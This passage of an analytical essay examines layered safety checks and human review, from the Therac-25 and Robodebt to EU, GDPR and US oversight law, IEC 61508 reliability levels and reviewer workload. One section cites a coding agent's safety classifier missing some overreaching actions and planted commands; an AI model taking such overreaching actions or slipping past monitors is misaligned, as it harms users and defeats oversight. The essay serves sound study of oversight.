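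An earlier model, the Therac-20, had hardware *interlocks*, devices that physically prevent the beam from operating unless the machine is set up safely. On the Therac-25, the manufacturer relied on software for much of this protection but left the software out of its first safety analysis.

The software regularly skipped one of its own checks. It used a counter to decide whether to test the position of the equipment that shapes the beam, and zero meant no test was needed. The program added one to the counter on each pass, but the counter could only hold numbers up to 255, so on every 256th pass it returned to zero and the program skipped the test. An inspector who saw the check work 200 times in a row could easily have concluded that it always worked.

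The operator was then the only one left to notice trouble. According to *The Operator Interface*, the machine's error messages were cryptic, and some consisted of little more than the word "malfunction". After a less serious error, the machine paused, and the operator could resume treatment by pressing the "P" key. Operators could do this up to five times before a full reset was necessary. They saw these messages so often that they got used to pressing the key. A developer who approves a long series of prompts is in much the same position, but can at least read the command.

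*The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that the Therac-20 contained the same software error that contributed to two deaths in Tyler, Texas, but that its hardware interlocks limited the consequences. The Therac-20 and Therac-25 differed in other ways, so the comparison is imperfect, but it comes closer than most accident reports to showing what happens with and without a particular check.

In 1987 the Therac-25's manufacturer announced a circuit that would detect an unsafe level of radiation and stop the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe this as an independent safety mechanism against a wide range of hardware and software faults. Because the circuit measured radiation directly, it was useful even against errors that nobody had discovered. But a hardware safeguard isn't necessarily independent of the software. In *The Therac-25*, written 30 years later, Leveson observes that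 software often controls the hardware backups that remain, in which case one programming error might disable both the software and its backup.

### Debts that nobody checked

Robodebt was an Australian government scheme to recover welfare payments from people who had supposedly earned more than they declared. Before it began in 2015, the welfare agency used something like a cascade, in which software compared declared incomes with tax records and officers reviewed about 20,000 of the most suspicious files a year. For each file, they looked through the records, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked employers for exact pay details.

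Robodebt kept the software and removed most of the officers' work, according to the Royal Commission's overview, reprinted in the Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The government planned to examine 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years, which would have taken officers 43 years at the old pace.

The software took the income an employer had reported, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across the fortnights. Suppose a student earned $1,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost the job and correctly declared no income while on benefits for the other half. Averaging gives $500 for every fortnight, so the student appears to have failed to declare $500 in each fortnight on benefits. The law required the agency to use people's actual earnings in each fortnight.

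Only the person receiving the notice could now stop a wrong debt. Recipients had to find proof of earnings from up to five years earlier, although the agency's website had told them to keep payslips for six months. Some letters went to old addresses. The agency also left its compliance staff's telephone number off the letters to make people respond online. In the 2015 pilots, only about 40% of people made contact, and the software processed the other cases much as if those people had agreed.

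The Robodebt Royal Commission concluded that, if the pilot was typical, 60% of the planned reviews would lead to debts that were probably wrong (extracted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*). The budget package containing Robodebt was supposed to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly through Robodebt itself. The government eventually repaid $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion in debts. The Commission knew of a number of people who had died by suicide after the government claimed debts from them.

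The people running the scheme already had evidence of its problems and didn't act on it. The pilot had produced alarming results, staff had warned of errors, and government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. A few officers could also have audited ten randomly chosen notices by checking them with employers within weeks. If half of all notices were wrong, the chance that all ten would be right is about one in a thousand. But this audit would have helped only if the auditors had the power to stop the notices or make the results public.

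The Commonwealth Ombudsman, which was legally independent of the departments but relied on them for the facts, investigated in 2017 and found that the scheme complied with the law. Officials had falsely told the Ombudsman that they had adjusted the scheme after the 2014 legal advice. The scheme was paused during the investigation, then resumed and continued for more than two years. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the original proposal for Cabinet. It classed both officials' actions as serious corrupt conduct, but found too little admissible evidence to refer either for prosecution.

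The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that people affected by automated decisions have a clear way to seek a review, that agencies publish the rules their software follows, and that an independent body audit such systems. It also recommended a legal duty for departments to help the Ombudsman with investigations, which addresses the weakness that let the scheme resume.

### When an extra check backfires

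Uber, the maker of the Therac-25 and the Australian government all removed checks, but adding as many as possible isn't necessarily safer. In *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, considered whether hiring more guards after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would make nuclear sites safer, and described three ways in which extra protection can backfire.

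Adding safeguards can fail to make a system safer for three reasons. The first is common-cause failure, including failures that the new safeguard introduces. For example, a guard hired to stop thieves might help them instead. If one guard in a thousand would do so, a site with five guards has about a 0.5% chance of employing at least one such guard, and a site with fifty has about a 4.9% chance. The second is that people shift responsibility to each other, as in the laboratory experiments on shared tasks. The third is that an organisation that feels better protected may take more risks and lose the safety it gained.

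The 737 MAX is a good example of added protection causing a failure. Boeing introduced MCAS to improve the aircraft's handling, but one faulty sensor could make it push the nose down repeatedly. The second sensor offered no protection because MCAS didn't require the two to agree.

The evidence that people take less care when they share a task is mixed. Uber's engineers relied on the operator to handle emergencies, and the operator let the software do the driving. But the operator was watching television on a phone while working alone, when someone with no human partner should have been more careful if sharing a task makes people careless. The NTSB treats removing the second operator as reducing safety, but it doesn't measure how much two operators would have caught. The flight-simulator experiment with pairs of students found no benefit from a second person, but it didn't test whether a colleague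 in the next seat would discourage phone use.

Riskier operation fits the cases best, though in a slightly different form from the one Sagan described. Uber's tablet made the operator's job easier, so the company halved the crew and ran more cars. The Therac-25's manufacturer trusted its software enough to drop hardware protection. Both companies treated a new safeguard as a reason to remove an old one. Robodebt went further, because the Ombudsman's mistaken approval helped the government defend the scheme. An outside reviewer who is easily misled can be worse than none if their approval quiets other critics.

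The best evidence against Sagan's argument also comes from aviation. Airliners have duplicate engines, hydraulic systems, computers and pilots, and fatal accidents per flight are far rarer than they were in the 1960s. An engine failure over the ocean, once an emergency, now usually ends in an unplanned landing. This record would be very hard to explain if redundancy generally made things worse.

Redundancy is only one reason flying has become safer. Engines, navigation, weather forecasting and training have improved too, and long-distance airliners have gone from four engines to two as engines became more reliable. According to the NTSB, American regulators' approach to safe design also requires engineers to consider combinations of failures as well as single ones. That analysis was incomplete for the MAX, because nobody had examined the sensor fault together with its effect on the pilots,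 and the crashes involved that combination.

Sagan and the defenders of redundancy can therefore both be right. His argument is a reason to ask what else a new check might break and what the organisation will stop doing once it has the check, but not to remove a safeguard that works. None of these four cases shows that removing a safeguard made anyone safer.

### The accidents that didn't happen

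Investigators study cases that went wrong, so their reports can't show how often the same arrangement works. Uber's cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. The Lion Air captain who dealt with MCAS successfully is in the record mainly because the aircraft crashed on its next flight. Otherwise, the only record of his success might have been a note in a maintenance log.

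Investigators can also easily find a missing check after an accident, because most organisations have dropped some check at some point. Suppose a thousand companies remove the same safeguard and one of them has a serious accident. Investigators will correctly report that the safeguard was missing, but to learn how much its removal raised the risk, someone would have to compare the accident rate at those companies with the rate at companies that kept it.

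Tests that replay an accident with the safeguard in place are stronger evidence, but they cover only that accident and don't measure the harm the safeguard might do in other situations. Volvo's simulation doesn't show how often two braking systems would have stopped the car for no reason. After the crash, Uber removed the one-second pause and reported no increase in unnecessary hard braking, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph.

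Companies could count some of the accidents that people prevent. When Uber's operators took over from the software, the tablet prompted them to mark whether the situation had been potentially hazardous. Checking those reports against the video would give a rough count of the dangerous cases that operators caught. The count would leave out cases they missed without consequence, because an operator who is looking at a phone doesn't take over and has nothing to report.

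## What laws and safety standards require of human review

To prevent such failures, some laws require that a person can review or overrule the software. Safety standards for factories, nuclear plants and aircraft usually require a level of reliability instead, and engineers have to show that the whole system reaches it, whether or not it includes a person. The difference matters for layered checks because an organisation can appoint a reviewer without finding out how many errors that reviewer catches.

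### Understanding, overriding and stopping the software

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or assesses whether someone can repay a loan. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Under the official text, reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse its output in any particular situation, and to halt it safely with a "stop" button or something similar.

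Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. This requirement is weak, because students in the flight-simulator experiments who had learned about the bias missed as many unannounced events as those who hadn't.

The Act is stricter about software that identifies people remotely, for example by their faces. An organisation can't act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. This separation is important, since nurses who double-checked medicines usually already knew their colleague's conclusion. But EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match may do the most harm.

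None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect for most high-risk systems in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the date, partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 will apply to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, from 2 December 2027. It will apply to AI in products that have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems already in use before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank that starts using a credit-scoring program in November 2027 would therefore not come under Article 14 unless the program's design later changed significantly.

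### Decisions that software makes alone

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them (quoted in The DPO Centre's *Article 22*). Ireland's Data Protection Commission explains in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* that an organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes this necessary, the law authorises it or the person expressly consents. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

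The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to have somebody sign every decision. The EU's Court of Justice made it harder to avoid the rule this way in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It ruled that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. By the same reasoning, the automated check may be the decisive step in a cascade even if a person signs at the end.

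The EU's rules on automated decisions may soon loosen. The European Commission has proposed turning Article 22 from a right into a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. A draft from the Council of the EU (2026), which represents the member states, kept the wording of a right but added that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have made it. The Council agreed its position in October (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), but the European Parliament hadn't yet adopted its own, according to The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026).

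According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 explain that human involvement can't remove a system's high-risk status under the AI Act, because it doesn't change what the system is for.

### Colorado and California

Whether California's rules apply, as with the GDPR, depends on how much a person does. The state's privacy agency, the CPPA, confirms in *FSOR Appendix B* that the rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. According to Manatt's *California Finalizes Rules on Automated Decisionmaking, Risk Assessments & Cybersecurity Audits*, a decision falls outside them if a reviewer knows how to interpret the software's output, analyses it alongside other information, and has the authority to change the decision. This test is much better than requiring only a signature, but it doesn't measure how many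 errors the reviewer catches, and a reviewer could meet all three conditions and still miss most of them.

Colorado's legislators replaced their AI law in May 2026. The new law covers automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about consumers, so a company can't avoid it just by having a person make the final decision. It takes effect on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

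The law firm Lowenstein Sandler explains that after an adverse decision, a consumer in Colorado can correct wrong data and ask for "meaningful human review", but only where this is commercially reasonable. In effect, the affected person decides which cases to escalate. This requires few reviewers, and they see cases where somebody thinks there has been a mistake. But people have to know that they can object, and a company with a long queue might argue that further reviews aren't commercially reasonable.

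### Standards that set a failure rate

IEC 61508 is an international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that shuts a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. Engineers work out how much a safeguard must reduce the risk, then choose one of four *safety integrity levels*. For safeguards needed no more than about once a year, each level sets the share of those occasions on which the safeguard may fail.

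| Safety integrity level | Permitted failures when needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% to 10% |
| 2 | 0.1% to 1% |
| 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% |

The standard also requires engineers to account for components failing from a common cause. One of its methods is a checklist that awards points for keeping components apart, using different technologies and having different people maintain them. The score determines beta, the share of failures that affect all the components at once, which is usually between 1% and 10% for sensors.

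Suppose two sensors each fail 0.5% of the time, and either can shut the valve. If their failures were independent, both would fail about 0.0025% of the time, and the pair would qualify for level 4. With a beta of 5%, they fail together about 0.027% of the time, about ten times as often, and the pair reaches only level 3.

Few of the checks described earlier would reach even level 1. Claude Code's classifier missed 17% of the overreaching actions in one test and 11% of the planted commands in another, while the human testers missed 86% of the same planted commands. These comparisons are loose, because a coding agent may take dangerous actions far more than once a year. For safeguards in frequent use, IEC 61508 uses the number of dangerous failures per hour, and level 1 allows at most one in 100,000 hours. The invented company that lets 14 or 15 harmful actions through each day would have about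 60,000 times that rate. But its losses are financial, so an engineer might decide that they don't require any safety integrity level.

The numerical targets for failure rates deal mainly with hardware that breaks at random. Engineers can't predict the rate of an unknown programming error from the wear on a component, so for software mistakes the standard prescribes design and testing methods that become more demanding at each level.

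### Different equipment and a second pilot

In February 1983, two breakers that should have shut down a reactor at the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open on an automatic signal. Both contained the same type of poorly maintained device. An operator shut the reactor down by hand within half a minute, using a separate mechanism. The following year, the NRC required plants to install backup equipment that differs from the main shutdown system.

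The NRC later applied the same thinking to digital controls. Designers have to consider whether one software fault could disable a safety function throughout the plant. If it could, they generally need a different form of protection that is unlikely to fail for the same reason. An operator with a manual control can provide that protection, but only if an analysis shows that the operator would have enough time. British nuclear regulators also limit how reliable designers may claim a system is. For a system built from identical parts, they don't normally accept a claim of less than one failure in 100,000 demands, even if calculations give a lower failure rate, and they expect a more cautious figure for complex or novel systems.

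The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) judges safety by comparison rather than against a fixed number. Manufacturers had proposed leaving one pilot at the controls during the cruise while the other rests. A study for EASA, published in 2025, concluded that with current cockpits, nobody could yet show this to be as safe as having two pilots on duty. The lone pilot might fall ill or fall asleep, a colleague woken in an emergency takes time to become alert, and nobody is there to cross-check. The study didn't prove that such flights would cause more accidents, but EASA put the burden of proof on those who wanted to remove a pilot. Uber didn't have to meet a similar burden before it removed its second operator.

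### Do legally required reviewers catch errors?

Ben Green (2022) examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require officials to keep the discretion to overrule it, and others require "meaningful" involvement from them. Green argued that people can't do what these policies require, because they judge the quality of automated advice poorly and often fail to correct its mistakes. He also argued that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed software, because agencies can adopt it assuming that someone will catch its errors.

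The experiments on automation bias support Green's first argument, although they also show that catch rates vary widely with the task. His second is harder to test, since nobody can observe which systems agencies would have rejected if they couldn't promise human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, describes a case that fits the second argument in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025). IBM's Watson for Oncology sometimes recommended unsafe cancer treatments. Its providers assumed that doctors would catch the errors, but many doctors lacked the time to challenge the system or didn't understand it well enough to do so.

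The best direct test comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. About 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions, some with an AI system's recommendations and some without. One version of the system was designed to reduce bias and another wasn't. The EDPS reports that participants were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the discriminatory ones, and that they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. The researchers, Gaudeul and colleagues, also found that people made less biased choices when they used the fair system. Improving the software therefore did more for fairness than relying on overseers to correct it.

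Discrimination may be especially hard for a reviewer to catch. A single biased rejection can look reasonable, and the bias becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions. A reviewer who couldn't spot it might still notice that a loan application lists the wrong income. The experiment is good evidence against relying on case-by-case review to prevent discrimination, but it doesn't show how often reviewers catch other kinds of error.

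The EDPS adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. Reviewers need a way to intervene, enough information to evaluate a decision, real authority to overrule it, and intentions that fit the job. Polish employment offices failed to provide several of these between 2014 and 2019, when software sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of help. Advisers could formally overrule the software, but they had too much work and too little training, and some local managers discouraged or banned them from doing so. Under California's test, an adviser banned from overruling the software wouldn't count as human involvement.

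### What error rates leave out

Supporters of human review can accept most of this evidence and still want a person in the process, for reasons that error rates don't measure. One is that someone who is refused a benefit can hold an official responsible and argue their case to somebody with the power to change the decision. Another is dignity. Thomas Helbing's *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the GDPR's rule with protecting people from becoming "the mere object of a machine decision".

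This is a good argument for giving people access to a human decision-maker, but it doesn't justify a reviewer who approves everything unread. An official who signs 500 decisions a day without looking can't explain any of them. The official may also take the blame for a system they couldn't control. After the Tempe crash, prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had broken the rules, but Uber's managers had chosen the braking delay and the one-person crew. Accountability would be more useful if it also applied to the people who set thresholds and staffing levels.

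Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, raises a related objection to automated layers. A person who is accountable for a decision but relies on an unverified AI check is certifying something that no one has reviewed. A manager can answer part of this objection by taking responsibility for the check as a whole, provided someone has measured what it misses. But the manager still can't give a particular applicant the reasons for a decision that nobody examined.

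People can contest decisions without a person reviewing every case in advance, as long as someone can review a case on request. Dignity may require more, because being heard matters in itself. A defendant facing prison, for example, may deserve a hearing before a judge even if software would be slightly more accurate. Dignity much less clearly requires a person to approve a routine shell command. Article 14 and Article 22 wouldn't usually cover such commands anyway, since the commands seldom decide anything about a particular individual.

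### Testing the rules on unread mammograms

In the Córdoba trial, software cleared 19,917 screening examinations that no radiologist would have read under the new method. Suppose a European health service adopted the method permanently.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act probably allows software to clear mammograms without a radiologist seeing them. Mammography software is a medical device, so the duties would normally apply from August 2028. The article requires people to be able to oversee the system and override its output, but not to look at every output. Where legislators wanted people to confirm each result, as with remote biometric identification, they wrote that into the text. A screening service would still need radiologists who monitor the software, can call up any image and can stop the automatic clearing. However, a radiologist arguably can't override a result "in any particular situation"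 if nobody sees the image, and no court has settled this.

The GDPR is a bigger obstacle. Clearing an image means a woman gets no further tests until her next screening, which could affect her seriously if she has cancer. If a court considered this a decision with significant effects, it would clearly be a solely automated one. Because the decision uses health data, the service would need either her explicit consent or a law based on a substantial public interest, and suitable safeguards. One safeguard could be a right to have a radiologist read the image. If 1% of the women whose images were cleared asked for this, radiologists would have about 200 more examinations to read, a small addition to the 22,768 readings they did under the new method.

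A right like Colorado's would do little for these women, because it applies only after an adverse outcome. A woman whose cancer is missed is told that none was found, so she has no reason to ask for a review. Women the software flags can object to a false alarm, but radiologists already read their images.

Whether the software meets a reliability standard depends on cancers that nobody has found yet. It cleared 11 of the 252 cancers that the trial detected, a miss rate of 4.4%. But about 50 more cancers would probably appear between screenings, and if the software had cleared all of those examinations too, the rate would be about 20%. The true rate is probably somewhere in between, so the trial alone can't show whether the software stays under the 10% limit for level 1. Ordinary double reading also misses cancers, so a fairer question, based on EASA's approach, is whether women are at least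 as safe as they were with two readers. Answering it would take a randomised trial.

### Evidence a regulator could ask for

Inspectors can easily confirm that a stop button exists. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out that traditional compliance tests can't easily establish whether human oversight is effective. It adds that Argentina, Bahrain, Uganda and South Africa already have similar but less specific requirements, so the problem isn't confined to Europe. Green proposed requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm, and to show evidence that people can oversee it, before they introduce it.

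A regulator could start with the miss rate of the automated checks, measured separately for each serious kind of harm. It takes 29 representative harmful cases, all caught, to show with 95% confidence that a check meets the 10% limit for level 1. The organisation should also report how many harmful cases got past every check, to show how often the checks fail together.

It would also have to audit a random sample of what the checks passed. The EDPS warns that errors may go unnoticed in groups that the sample barely covers, and recommends representative samples with more scrutiny of risky or uncertain cases. A second reading of a few hundred cleared mammograms would reveal some errors, but these readings would have to continue alongside a count of the cancers that appear later.

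Reviewers' workload is easier to measure. Naito expresses the basic limit as *V* × *L* ≤ *C*, where *V* is the number of cases, *L* is the time a proper review takes and *C* is the reviewers' available time. If 500 cases a day need six minutes each, reviewing them all takes 50 hours. Five reviewers with six hours each have 30 hours, enough to review only 60% of the cases properly. An organisation that reports a full human review of all 500 is either cutting the reviews short or miscounting them.

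Research on patent offices suggests that overloaded reviewers become less thorough. When promotions left examiners with fewer hours per application, they searched less and granted more patents, and the patents were less likely to be valid. Hiring may not solve the problem for long. If the workload grows by 30% a year and capacity is otherwise fixed, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years. Naito's model is theoretical, and it concerns fields where anyone can submit more work, such as patent applications and court filings. Hospitals largely control how many patients they examine, so they may be able to keep up. A regulator could still require any organisation to state in advance what it will do when *V* × *L* exceeds *C*, instead of leaving reviewers to hurry.

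The rate at which reviewers agree with the software is a poor substitute for these figures. An audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases, according to the EDPS. As with the approval rates for coding agents, this figure alone can't show whether the officers trusted the software too much. Planting cases with deliberately wrong recommendations could help test this, as long as nobody acted on them outside the test.

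The EDPS also recommends planting test cases to keep reviewers alert. A regulator could supply some of them, so that organisations couldn't train their staff or software on them beforehand. The cases would have to be varied and hard to recognise as tests. If reviewers caught 80 out of 100, their true catch rate on cases of that kind would probably lie between 71% and 87%.

These measurements also go out of date, so a regulator would need new results whenever the software, the cases or the reviewers' workload changes substantially.
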